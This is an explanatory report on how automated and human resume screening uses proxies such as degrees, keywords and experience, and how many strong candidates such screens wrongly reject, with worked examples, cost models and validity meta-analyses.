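# Proxy-based resume screening and the exclusion of strong candidates

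## What happens to an application before a recruiter reads it?

Resume screening is the stage of hiring at which an employer decides which applications deserve a closer look. Large employers rely on software for much of it because they receive so many applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship and Google received more than 3 million in the same year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Employers usually use an applicant tracking system (ATS), a program that receives, stores and sorts applications and often filters or ranks them. A screen is any step that decides which applications go forward, whether by rule, by score or by a person's judgment.

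A resume screen can't observe how well an applicant would do the job, so it relies on a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for job performance. Most employers' systems treat a college degree or a precisely worded skill as a proxy for ability and work ethic, according to *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. Recruiters also judge by proxy, since a person who skims a resume for a few seconds sees the same degree and dates.

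### From submission to short list

In this invented example, Marian Doyle applies for a job as an accounts payable specialist at a hospital. The hospital wants a bachelor's degree and three years' experience, and its posting names five skills: accounts payable, SAP (a business software package), Excel, reconciliation and vendor management. Doyle has spent six years paying suppliers for a furniture wholesaler. Her resume says that she matched supplier bills to deliveries and kept the payment spreadsheets, and it mentions SAP once. She left college after two years, and she was out of work for nine months in 2024 while she looked after her father. In the example, she would do the job well, but a real hospital that turned her down would never find out.

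Doyle fills in a web form and attaches her resume. The ATS parses the file, extracting employers, dates and skills from free text into database fields. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) say that parsing is still hard because resumes vary so much in layout and phrasing. If the parser drops the end date of Doyle's last job, every later step uses an incorrect work history. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Insights Report* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 21% said that formatting or parsing trouble made resumes harder to review.

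The applicant next answers knockout questions, such as whether she is allowed to work in the country and whether she has a bachelor's degree. A knockout filter removes an application for one missing or unwanted attribute, whatever else the application contains. Doyle answers no to the question about a degree, and if the hospital has set that answer to "reject", the filter removes her application. Some employers instead send applications that fail to a person. Other filters apply the same logic to the parsed fields and can require a licence, a minimum number of years of experience, or no employment gap longer than six months. Of the employers Fuller and colleagues asked, 48% applied the employment-gap filter to mid-skill jobs.

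The ATS ranks the remaining applications, and a recruiter works down the list from the top, picking people to interview until she has enough. In the system Punzi and colleagues describe, human staff make the final decision, but they choose from a list that the software has already ordered.

### Four ways to compare a resume with a job

*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes how employers began with rules and keyword counts, then moved to software that compares meanings, and most recently to language models. Models fitted to an employer's past hires came in between and work on a different principle from the rest.

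A keyword screen counts matches. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026), the rule takes one line. If $K_j$ is the set of keywords in the job description and $K_c$ the set of terms in the resume, the application passes when

$$|K_c \cap K_j| \ge \kappa,$$

that is, when the two share at least $\kappa$ terms. With five keywords and a threshold of three, Doyle scores one, for SAP, and fails. Her "supplier bills" count for nothing. An applicant who had pasted all five phrases into a skills list, and had never paid an invoice, would pass.

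How much literal keyword matching misses depends on how applicants write. In *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026), applicants for machine-learning jobs conveyed soft skills 1,354 times but named them only 347 times, so a keyword count would have missed 74.4%. For leadership, it would have caught 14 of 115 mentions. These figures measure missed mentions of skills, not rejected applicants, and keyword matching probably misses soft skills more often than programming languages.

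Text similarity was the answer to that problem. A model turns each document into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{v}_j}{\|\mathbf{v}_c\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}.$$

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the job is (3, 4) and Doyle's resume is (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A landscape gardener's resume at (4, −3) gets (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Doyle scores well because "paying suppliers" is close to "accounts payable" in ordinary usage. Resemblance to the posting is therefore a better proxy than shared words, but it also gives a high score to the resume of someone who sold accounts payable software and never used it.

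The third kind of screen takes its standard from past applicants rather than from the posting. A developer collects old applications, labels each one (hired or not hired, say) and fits a model that predicts the label from the resume. Suppose the hospital hired 40 of its last 200 applicants with degrees and 5 of 100 without. A model fitted only to these figures would give degree holders a score of 20% and Doyle a score of 5%. The scores would accurately reflect whom the hospital tends to hire, but the data don't show whether the other 95 applicants without degrees could have done the work. The World Economic Forum article describes the best-known failure of this type, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down resumes containing the word "women's". A developer can instead use current employees' job ratings as labels, which comes closer to what the employer cares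 about. But only people who passed the old screen have ratings, so the model can't learn from applicants who were mistakenly rejected, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

General language models, the kind behind chatbots, need no hiring history. The employer supplies the resume, the job description and an instruction to rate the match. In *MLAR* (2025), a test system used Google's Gemini to extract the fields from 2,400 resumes and then to score resumes against job descriptions from 0 to 100. Such a model would very likely recognize Doyle's six years as accounts payable experience. But the job description would also include the degree requirement, and her score could be 80 or 50 depending on how the instruction treats requirements and how the model weighs them. Anyone can recount keywords, but Punzi and colleagues note that an employer renting a closed model has little means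 of checking how it reached a score.

### Counting the mistakes

A strong candidate is someone who would do the job well. A screen produces a false negative when it rejects a strong candidate, and a false positive when it passes someone who would do the job badly. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and a screen passes 25 people, 12 of them strong. It has produced 8 false negatives (40% of the strong candidates) and 13 false positives. The employer will interview the 13 but never meet the 8. If the employer had room to interview only 10 people, even a perfect screen would have to reject 10 strong candidates, but the reason would be a lack of places and not a screening error.

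Reducing the number of qualified candidates a screen rejects can increase the number of unqualified candidates it lets through. In *The Algorithmic Barrier*, Fofanah (2026) tested this on 1,000 artificial resume-job pairs, counting candidates as qualified if they had at least 80% of the required skills, however their resumes worded them. Of the 500 qualified candidates, a keyword screen rejected 239 and a similarity screen 51. But the published rates imply that the keyword screen let through roughly 30 unqualified candidates and the similarity screen nearly 290. Fofanah deliberately varied the wording and says the figures do not measure real hiring. On a combined measure of both errors, where 1 is perfect, the keyword screen scored 0.92 and the similarity screen 0.73 when applicants used standard terms, but 0.28 and 0.69 when the wording varied most.

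Validity is how well a screen's score tracks what it is meant to predict. It is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose five hires had screening scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a year later their manager ranked them 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, with 5 the best. The correlation is 0.3. The top scorer turned out second best, and the best worker had a middling score. A screen with a validity of 0.3 is better than choosing at random, but it can still easily put a candidate like Doyle in the wrong half of the list.

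The selection rate is the share of a group's applications that the screen passes. US regulators and courts use it in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for adverse impact that flags a screen when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The calculation does not take applicants' ability into account. If a screen passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30/50 = 0.6, and the rule flags it. If the screen passed 40% of women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, and the rule would not flag it.

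### How common the software is

Jobscan (2026), which sells resume tools, detected an ATS at 487 of the Fortune 500. This doesn't show how many of those companies screen applications with it, since a company can use an ATS just to store them. In the Resume Genius survey, 71% of managers said their company had an ATS. Asked how they used it, 49% said they still reviewed resumes personally, with the system flagging or ordering them, and 37% said they let it screen out applications by criteria they had set.

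Estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. That figure covers any recruiting use, including writing job advertisements. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Six months later, Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found that 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers said they used AI to screen resumes, up from 35% in 2025. Resume Genius, which sells resume software, calls the comparison with 2025 directional because some of its questions had changed. Six months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two surveys, which asked different people different questions. In Britain, 31% of organizations used AI or machine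 learning in hiring in 2024, up from 16% in 2022, according to a survey by the personnel institute CIPD cited in Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers*. Because the largest employers adopt AI first and receive the most applications, the share of applications screened by AI is probably higher than the share of employers that screen with it.

The World Economic Forum article gives a much higher figure, stating that more than 90% of employers use an automated system to filter or rank applications. The report by Fuller and colleagues has nearly the same wording, but its figures describe how employers used "their" system, so they cover only employers that had one. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, all at firms with 50 or more employees. Of these, 63% had the relevant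 kind of recruiting software (75% in the United States). Among employers with a system, 94% used it to filter or rank candidates for mid-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill jobs, or about 59% and 58% of all employers surveyed. These percentages exclude small firms and count ranking together with rejection.

### Does the software reject anyone by itself?

For *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025. Only two had systems that automatically rejected applications based on their content, for example if the match was below 75%. However, 84% used knockout questions, and one human resources executive guessed that a single question about residence and visa sponsorship removed about 30% of applicants for her technical jobs. Enhancv found no source for the common claim that an ATS rejects 75% of resumes before a human sees them. Its 25 interviews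 are too few to establish a rate, and the company sells a resume builder.

By contrast, HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, a trade-press account of a poll, reported that three in four companies allowed AI to reject candidates without human review, and only 26% required a person to oversee every rejection. But 62% of the same companies thought it very or extremely likely that AI would run their entire hiring process by the end of 2026, a result unlike anything in the year's other surveys. In the *Hiring Insights* survey, 6% of managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said that it screened some people out under rules that humans had set. Automatic rejection based on an application's content does happen, though how often is still unclear. *The Technological Rejection* (Islam, 2026) discusses a keyword filter that reportedly rejected a hiring manager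 who had applied for an opening on his own team.

Much of the disagreement between recruiters and applicants comes from the word "reject". Recruiters use it to mean that the system changes an application's status to "rejected" with nobody involved, while applicants mean that nobody read what they sent. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, the software ranks them, and the recruiter stops after the first 100 because she has eight good people to interview. No rule rejected the application ranked 900th, and it may stay marked "under review" until the posting closes. But the ranking and the recruiter's stopping point together formed a screen with a selection rate of 10%, which excluded that applicant.

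Removing the ranking would not get that application read. Several of Enhancv's recruiters described reading applications in order of arrival and stopping, or closing the posting, after the first few hundred. One called it "first-come, first-served". Arrival time is a worse proxy for ability than almost anything on a resume, and recruiters chose it themselves. An employer can find a knockout rule in its settings and delete it, but the point where a recruiter stops reading depends on how many people apply and how much time there is, so with the same resume and score, Doyle's application is read when 80 people apply but not when 1,000 do.

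## How do speed and cost targets shape the screen?

US employers using Greenhouse's applicant tracking system (ATS) received 194 applications per hire in the first eight months of 2026, according to *The Hire Standard* (Greenhouse, 2026), which draws on 161.8 million applications. Of every 1,000 applications, 75 reached screening, 32 led to a first interview and 5 led to a hire. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) reports 291 applications per hire in early 2026 among customers of Ashby, another ATS maker, up from about 100 in early 2021.

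The Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) reported 141 applications per graduate job in Britain. The average two decades ago was 38, according to *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026). Tyler attributes the growth to a shortage of graduate jobs, applicants who apply before deciding whether they want the job, AI tools that make applications quick to write, and employers' decisions to relax academic requirements.

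Most openings draw fewer applicants than these averages suggest. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026) reports that the software company Workday found a median of 69 applicants per filled job, up from 58 a year earlier. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) gives an average of 254 per opening on Greenhouse. Greenhouse's chief executive told Royle that famous employers get tens of thousands of applications for one job, while similar but lesser-known employers may get very few. Workday has different customers, but a lopsided distribution could produce both figures. For example, nine openings with 60 applicants each and one with 2,000 have a median of 60 and an average of 254. In that example, 79% of applicants are competing for the same job, so the typical applicant faces far more competition than the median suggests.

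By Perry's figures, the average recruiter made 7.3 hires a quarter and received 291 applications per hire, or about 2,100 applications a quarter and 33 per working day. At six minutes each, reading them all would take 212 hours, about two-fifths of the recruiter's time. That is expensive but possible, though it might not be possible at the largest employers. In SHRM's 2026 benchmarking survey, recruiters at organizations with at least 5,000 employees handled a median of 100 openings a year, up from 60 in 2025. If each opening drew 254 applications, reading them would take 2,540 hours a year, more than the roughly 2,080 hours in a full-time working year.

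### What employers measure

The usual measures of recruiting are time to fill and cost per hire. Time to fill is the number of days from when a vacancy opens until a candidate accepts the offer. Cost per hire is total spending on advertising, agencies, recruiters' pay, software and travel, divided by the number of hires. SHRM found medians of 39 days and $1,300 for non-executive jobs, and 45 days and $15,000 for executive ones. If a screen rejects a strong candidate and the employer hires someone else in the same time, neither measure changes.

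Far fewer organizations in the same survey, only 20%, measured quality of hire, mostly through appraisal scores, retention and interviews with managers or staff after the hire. The share was 23% in 2017 and 27% in 2022, according to SHRM's *2025 Recruiting Executives Benchmarking* (2025). These measures cover only people who were hired, so they don't show whether an employer rejected strong candidates. In Britain, *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that 31% of organizations tracked time to hire, up from 21% in 2024, and 19% measured the return on their recruitment spending.

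Perry offers some indirect evidence that quality has held up. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% in 2021 to about 4% in 2026, but interviewed candidates became more likely to get an offer, and Perry infers that they "tend to be the right fit". But an offer is the employer's own decision, so the higher offer rate doesn't show that these people did well afterward, or that the applicants who no longer got interviews would have done badly.

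Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School said in the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* that most employers reward recruiters for hiring quickly and cheaply, and don't evaluate them on whether the new employee becomes productive, stays or wins promotion. Fuller gave no figure for this, but his claim is consistent with how few employers measure the quality of their hires.

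A time target puts pressure on screening even when other stages cause the delay. SHRM's 2025 report divides time to fill into seven stages, including screening. The largest employers took a median of 61 days to fill non-executive jobs, compared with 44 for all employers, and spent nearly twice as long on approving vacancies, posting them and interviewing. A stricter screen can shorten interviewing by reducing the number of people interviewed, but it doesn't speed up approvals. Tyler describes graduate employers setting automatic score thresholds and closing applications early. In SHRM's 2026 survey of recruiting executives, 85% expected employers to make more use of tools such as chatbots and automated resume screening.

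### Three levels of proxy

Time to fill is itself a proxy, because the employer wants the job filled well. Proxies can therefore enter hiring at three levels: the attribute a screen checks, the target a developer trains a model to predict, and the goal managers set for the recruiting department.

The hospital's knockout question removes Marian Doyle because it uses one attribute, a degree, as a proxy for skill. The model fitted to the hospital's past hires gave her a score of only 5% because its training target is also a proxy, with having been hired standing in for doing the job well.

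When a department's goal is to fill jobs quickly, speed stands in for quality, and one can improve while the other declines. Recruiting News Network's *Planning for the unpredictable* reports that time to fill at 6,640 companies improved from 67 to 63 days after 2024, while early retention fell from around 94% to 85%. These figures don't show that faster hiring caused the drop in retention, but a department that looked only at time to fill would have counted the period as a success.

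Fixing one level leaves the errors at the others. Suppose the hospital deletes the degree question. Doyle's application now reaches the ranking, where the model still scores her at 5%. The developer removes degrees from the model's inputs, but the model still learns from past recruiters' choices. It can pick up whatever else set the chosen applicants apart, such as an unbroken work history, and Doyle has a nine-month gap. The developer then retrains the model on employees' job performance, and Doyle rises to 60th out of 300. The recruiter, who has 39 days to fill the job, finds eight good people among the first 45 and stops before reaching Doyle.

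If the hospital had started with the department's goal and judged the recruiter by how well her hires performed after a year, she might have read all 300 applications, but the knockout question would already have removed Doyle's. Fixing a problem at one level can also add to the pressure at another. Tyler notes that relaxing academic requirements brings in more applicants, and that stricter academic filters are among the most obvious ways to handle a large number of them.

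### When is another application worth reading?

Even an employer that cares only about hiring the best person has a reason to leave some applications unread. Reading one more application pays when

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the applicant is strong, $V$ is the gain over the person whom the employer would otherwise hire, and $c$ is the cost of reading.

Suppose that six minutes of the recruiter's time costs $4, and that one applicant in ten is strong. If the hospital would otherwise hire someone barely adequate, and a strong candidate would be worth $5,000 more, then $pV$ is $500 and the reading is clearly worthwhile. But $V$ shrinks as the recruiter finds strong people, because the next one has to be better than the best so far. Suppose the value of strong candidates to the hospital varies over a range of $10,000, with every value equally likely and the barely adequate person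 at the bottom. The best of $n$ strong candidates is then, on average, $n/(n+1)$ of the way up the range, so the expected gain from one more is

$$V_n = 10{,}000\left(\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1}\right) = \frac{10{,}000}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

| Strong candidates already found | $V$ | $pV$ | Worth $4 to read another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $500 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,667 | $167 | Yes |
| 8 | $111 | $11 | Yes |
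| 14 | $42 | $4.17 | Barely |
| 15 | $37 | $3.68 | No |

The recruiter should stop when she has found 15 strong candidates, which takes about 150 applications. If 300 people applied, roughly 15 more strong candidates are in the half she never reads. She should stop even earlier if the cost of interviews is included. Perry's figures imply about an hour of interviewing per interviewee for a business job. If that hour costs $50 and the recruiter interviews every strong candidate, the average cost per application rises to $9, and she should stop at 10 strong candidates.

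If Doyle's application comes right after those of the first 15 strong candidates, not reading it costs the hospital $37 on average. She would have had a 1 in 16 chance of being the best of the group, so if the job is worth $8,000 more to her than her next-best option, she loses $500 on average, more than 13 times as much as the hospital. The false negative costs the hospital little because it can hire someone nearly as good, but Doyle may not have another job open to her that is nearly as good.

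When the screen rejects Doyle, another applicant gets the job, which partly offsets her loss. The hospital has to turn away 29 of its 30 strong applicants in any case. The screen changes who gets the job, and that matters more if other employers reject Doyle for the same reason.

The recruiter's targets can make her stop too early even from the hospital's point of view, because she does the extra reading and the hospital gets the benefit. Suppose she counts the full cost of her time but only a tenth of the hospital's gain. By the same calculation, she stops after four strong candidates, or about 40 applications. Compared with stopping after 15, and leaving interviews aside, this saves $440 of reading time, about a third of SHRM's median cost per hire, but the person she hires is worth $1,375 less on average. The hospital is therefore $935 worse off on average, even though its cost per hire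 has fallen.

Employers can't know $p$ before reading an application, so they estimate it from proxies. One proxy is the overall quality of the applicant pool. In Hogarth and McCartney's survey, 58% of employers reported more applications from unsuitable candidates, and only 33% reported more from suitable ones. Another proxy is how the application arrived. In Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, job boards and company marketing produced 90% of applications but only 50% of hires, and referred candidates were 11 times as likely to be hired as people who applied on their own. These figures give a busy recruiter some reason to read referrals first, but a recruiter who reads every referral and only a fifth of the other applications will hire a larger share of the referrals even if both groups are equally strong.

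This argument does not justify rejecting people when the employer has no good alternative. If the hospital would otherwise leave the job empty at a cost of $10,000, spending $4 to read an application is worthwhile as long as the applicant has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being strong. Employers often say they are in this position. In SHRM's survey of recruiting executives, 49% named a lack of qualified candidates as a challenge, and Greenhouse found that a third of openings closed without a hire. Employers probably cancelled some of those openings for other reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many vacancies screening caused. But a recruiter who is short of candidates can read further down the list, whereas a knockout filter removes the same applicants whether the hospital has 15 good alternatives or none. Fuller said in the Harvard Gazette interview that employers accept some "collateral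 damage" from their rules but don't realize how much those rules contribute to the shortage they complain about.

### The case for speed

Slow hiring also loses strong candidates. Suppose that 3% of the hospital's remaining strong applicants take other jobs each working day. If the recruiter reads every application carefully and contacts nobody for 15 working days, 37% of them will be gone. A screen that wrongly rejects a quarter of the strong applicants but lets the recruiter call the rest the next day loses only 27% in total. At these invented rates, the less accurate method leaves the hospital with more strong candidates to choose from.

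Surveys suggest that slow or missing replies are common, though they don't measure how many strong candidates employers lose this way. Edmunds (2026), in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*, reports a survey by the software company Employment Hero in which 44% of workers said an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search, and a quarter had applied for a job that was already filled. A quarter of hiring managers said someone they had chosen had stopped replying. In Britain, Hogarth and McCartney found that fewer recruits were backing out of offers or resigning within 12 weeks. They attribute this mainly to the labour market but think faster hiring may have helped.

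Software also makes reading applications cheaper. If a program can assess an application for one cent, $pV$ exceeds $c$ for all 300 applicants in the hospital example, including those the recruiter would never have reached. This is a good reason to use a screen when applications would otherwise go unread, provided that the program's assessment is better than going by order of arrival. It is a weaker reason to use a knockout filter, which costs just as little to run but ignores everything in the application except the criterion it checks.

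The hospital's loss is the same whether a strong candidate takes another job while waiting or a fast screen wrongly rejects them. The rejected candidate, however, may still be looking for work.

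## How many strong candidates does an imperfect proxy turn away?

An employer can only estimate how many strong candidates it rejected, using three quantities: the share of applicants who are strong, the share the screen passes, and the screen's validity. The method comes from Taylor and Russell's 1939 tables in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, which gave the share of hires who would succeed in the job. *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) provides software that recomputes the tables and also reports a test's sensitivity, the probability that it passes a qualified person. The false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity.

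### A thousand applicants and a hundred places

Give each applicant a true quality $Y$ and a proxy score $X$. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them, $r$, is the screen's validity. The score is then a mixture of quality and noise:

$$X = rY + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to quality. An applicant is strong if $Y$ is at least $t$, and the screen passes anyone whose $X$ is at least $c$. The false-negative rate is the chance of scoring below the cut-off given high quality:

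$$\text{FNR} = P(X < c \mid Y \ge t).$$

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are strong, and the employer can interview 100. Both cut-offs are then 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the expected number of strong candidates who pass the screen, both in this case and if the screen instead passes 300 people to a recruiter.

| Validity | Strong candidates in the top 100 | Strong candidates in the top 300 |
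|---|---|---|
| 0 (random draw) | 10 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 65 |
| 1 (perfect) | 100 | 100 |

A screen with a validity of 0.3 passes more than twice as many strong candidates as a lottery, but still rejects 78 of the 100 strong candidates. Even an applicant at the level of the best 1 in 1,000 has only a 36% chance of passing, compared with 17% for someone who is just good enough to count as strong.

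Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.5 brings in ten more strong candidates. The employer could also gain ten by keeping the weaker screen and passing 167 people instead of 100. At six minutes each, a recruiter could read the extra 67 applications in less than seven hours. But she would still have to choose 100 of the 167 to interview, and she would make mistakes too. The same model applies to her choices, with $r$ as the validity of her judgment.

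### Several filters in a row

Suppose an employer uses five filters that each keep 90% of strong candidates, and the filters' mistakes are independent. The share of strong candidates who pass all five is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The employer therefore rejects about 41 of every 100 strong candidates, although each filter alone would reject only 10.

Real filters tend to reject some of the same people. A degree filter, a six-month gap filter and a keyword screen would each remove Marian Doyle, but she counts as only one lost candidate. Of 100 strong candidates, 90 would survive if all five filters rejected the same 10, and 50 would survive if each filter rejected a different 10. If strong candidates' scores on the five filters have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, about 71 survive.

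*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a software guide, works through a case with two filters. Half of the applicants are strong, and each filter passes half of all applicants. The filters have validities of 0.40 and 0.35, and their scores correlate at 0.30. About 30% of applicants pass both filters, compared with 25% if the scores were unrelated. The first filter alone would pass 63% of the strong candidates and the second 61%, while 42% pass both.

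An employer can also add the two scores together, so that a good result on one makes up for a poor result on the other. In this case, passing the same number of people on their combined score would keep 43% of the strong candidates, which is hardly better than using the filters in sequence. Using two reasonably valid filters in sequence therefore does little harm in itself. Adding filters with no validity is much worse. A filter that removes a tenth of applicants at random removes a tenth of the strong ones, and those who remain are no better on average. Five such filters would leave the employer with 59% of its strong candidates.

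### Too few places

In the first example there was a place for every strong candidate, so every false negative was due to the proxy. If $S$ is the number of strong candidates, $K$ the number of places and $T$ the number of strong candidates who pass, then for $S > K$ the number of strong candidates rejected splits into two parts:

$$S - T = (S - K) + (K - T).$$

Some strong candidates are rejected because there are too few places. One more is rejected for each place that goes to someone who is not strong, and only a better screen can reduce the number of these additional rejections.

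In the same guide's example with these proportions, 500 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and a screen with a validity of 0.35 passes 200 applicants. Of those, 139 are strong, so the screen rejects 361 strong candidates. A perfect screen that passed 200 would still have rejected 300. The poor proxy accounts for the other 61, though nobody could identify which of the 361 they were.

The false-negative rate alone can therefore be misleading. In another of the guide's examples, 600 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and two tests, each with a validity of 0.7, together pass 200 people, 194 of them strong. The false-negative rate is 68%, the same as in the first example, where the screen has a validity of 0.5. But of the 406 strong applicants rejected here, 400 are rejected for lack of places and only 6 because of the tests, whereas all 68 in the first example are rejected because of the proxy.

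This distinction also changes how to read simulations of resume software. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* used 1,000 artificial resume-job pairs and fixed in advance who was qualified. A keyword screen rejected 55% of qualified candidates, and a similarity screen rejected 8%. The paper describes the two screens as passing comparable numbers of people, but its figures imply otherwise. Of the people who passed, 62% were qualified under the keyword screen and 89% under the similarity screen. So for every 100 qualified candidates in the pool, the keyword screen passed about 73 people in total, and the similarity screen passed about 103. Even a perfect screen would have rejected 27 qualified candidates if it passed only 73 people. That leaves 28 of the keyword screen's 55 rejections due to poor matching, compared with 8 for the similarity screen. Similarity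 matching still does much better, but the gap is 20 percentage points rather than 47.

### How valid are the things on a resume?

The results above depend heavily on $r$. The main evidence on its value for real proxies comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies of how a predictor relates to job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain and update their large 2022 review, which lowered most of the estimates in a widely cited 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. The last column below applies each revised estimate to the example with 100 strong candidates and 100 places.

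| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Strong candidates passed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 12 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 17 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 22 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 26 |
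| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 28 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. In a work sample, applicants do tasks from the job. Both predict job performance far better than years of experience, which does barely better than picking at random. The ranges of validity are wide, though, so a carelessly designed structured interview could easily be less valid than a good test.

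Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, looked at experience people gained before joining an employer. Across 44 samples and 11,785 people, its correlation with job performance was 0.06. They caution employers against selecting people on the measures of experience they currently use. Six years of paying suppliers may well still help Doyle do the hospital's job, but an employer can learn little from the number of years about what she did in them or how well she did it.

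Grades seem to be more informative. An early version of *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) put the correlation between academic performance and job performance at 0.23. At that correlation, a screen would pass 18 of the 100 strong candidates. A real screen would probably pass slightly fewer, because the estimate corrects for errors in the grades and employers see uncorrected grades. Grades predicted performance better in jobs that resemble academic work, and they predicted training performance (0.37) better than job performance.

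Neither figure gives the validity of a degree requirement. Grades distinguish among people who studied, while a degree filter separates those who finished a degree from those who didn't. Sackett and colleagues' table has no entry for education, for newer methods such as computer-scored essays, or for the language models that now rate resumes.

The biographical questionnaire is an exception among measures of an applicant's past. It covers background and experience, much as a resume does, but its designers choose and weight the questions based on which answers went with good performance. Its validity of 0.38 suggests that resume screening is weak partly because of which facts employers pick and how they use them, and not only because it relies on a person's history.

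The structured interview's advantage is of limited use at the first stage of hiring, since few employers could interview 1,000 people. Sackett and colleagues note that such interviews don't readily suit high-volume screening. An employer that uses years of experience to choose its 100 interviewees loses 88 of the 100 strong candidates, and even a perfect interview could only pick from the other 12. A recruiter who counts years by eye would lose just as many as software would. The table has no figure for a recruiter's overall impression of a resume. The nearest is 0.19 for the unstructured interview, where the interviewer has a whole conversation to go on.

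In most of this evidence, "strong" means that a supervisor rated the person highly. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, acknowledge that their conclusions are limited to such ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees typically correlate at about 0.6. Researchers correct for this disagreement by dividing the observed validity by the square root of that figure, which raises an observed 0.25 to 0.32. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that ratings measure performance less well than this correction assumes, because actual performance explains only a small part of the differences in ratings. If so, good predictors of performance look worse than they are, and the model overstates how many strong candidates they reject. But a supervisor who is impressed by degrees may also rate graduates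 more highly, which would make a degree look more valid than it is.

### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers can compare scores with job performance only for people who have the job. If the employer used the score to choose them, nearly all of them scored well, and this narrow range makes the relationship between scores and performance look much weaker than it is among all applicants. This effect is called range restriction.

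Return to the screen with a validity of 0.3, and suppose the employer hires everyone in the top 10%. Their scores are only 41% as spread out as the applicants' scores, and the correlation between score and performance among them is just 0.13. A researcher who knows both spreads can recover the original figure. If $r'$ is the correlation among employees and $U$ is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees', the corrected validity is

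$$r = \frac{r'U}{\sqrt{1 - r'^2 + r'^2U^2}}.$$

With $r' = 0.13$ and $U = 2.43$, this gives 0.3 again.

Most studies don't report how widely applicants' test scores varied, so earlier meta-analyses took an average correction from the studies that did and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results. In the studies that reported the spread, the employer had generally used the test to choose among applicants. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually hired on some other basis. If that basis has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, hiring the top 10% on it leaves the test scores 89% as spread out as before, so the results need little correction. Applying the large correction from the previous example to such a study would raise an observed validity of 0.25 to 0.53. When Sackett and colleagues had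 no sound estimate of how much hiring had narrowed the spread, they made no correction, accepting that some validities would come out slightly too low.

Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that a lack of information about restriction isn't evidence that there was none. They report that employees' scores on cognitive tests are typically about 70% as spread out as applicants', compared with about 90% for personality traits, so leaving both uncorrected penalizes cognitive tests more. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national norms, adjusted downward. In their reply, Sackett and colleagues point to a 1984 meta-analysis in which the observed validity of cognitive tests was 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants when the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 when it did. One would expect this pattern if using a test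 to hire people restricts its range most.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the revised ranking "flawed and misleading" because it compares corrected validities with uncorrected ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections do not concern their rule for when to correct validities. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the validity of cognitive tests at 0.22 in data from this century, lower than either side's figure for older data.

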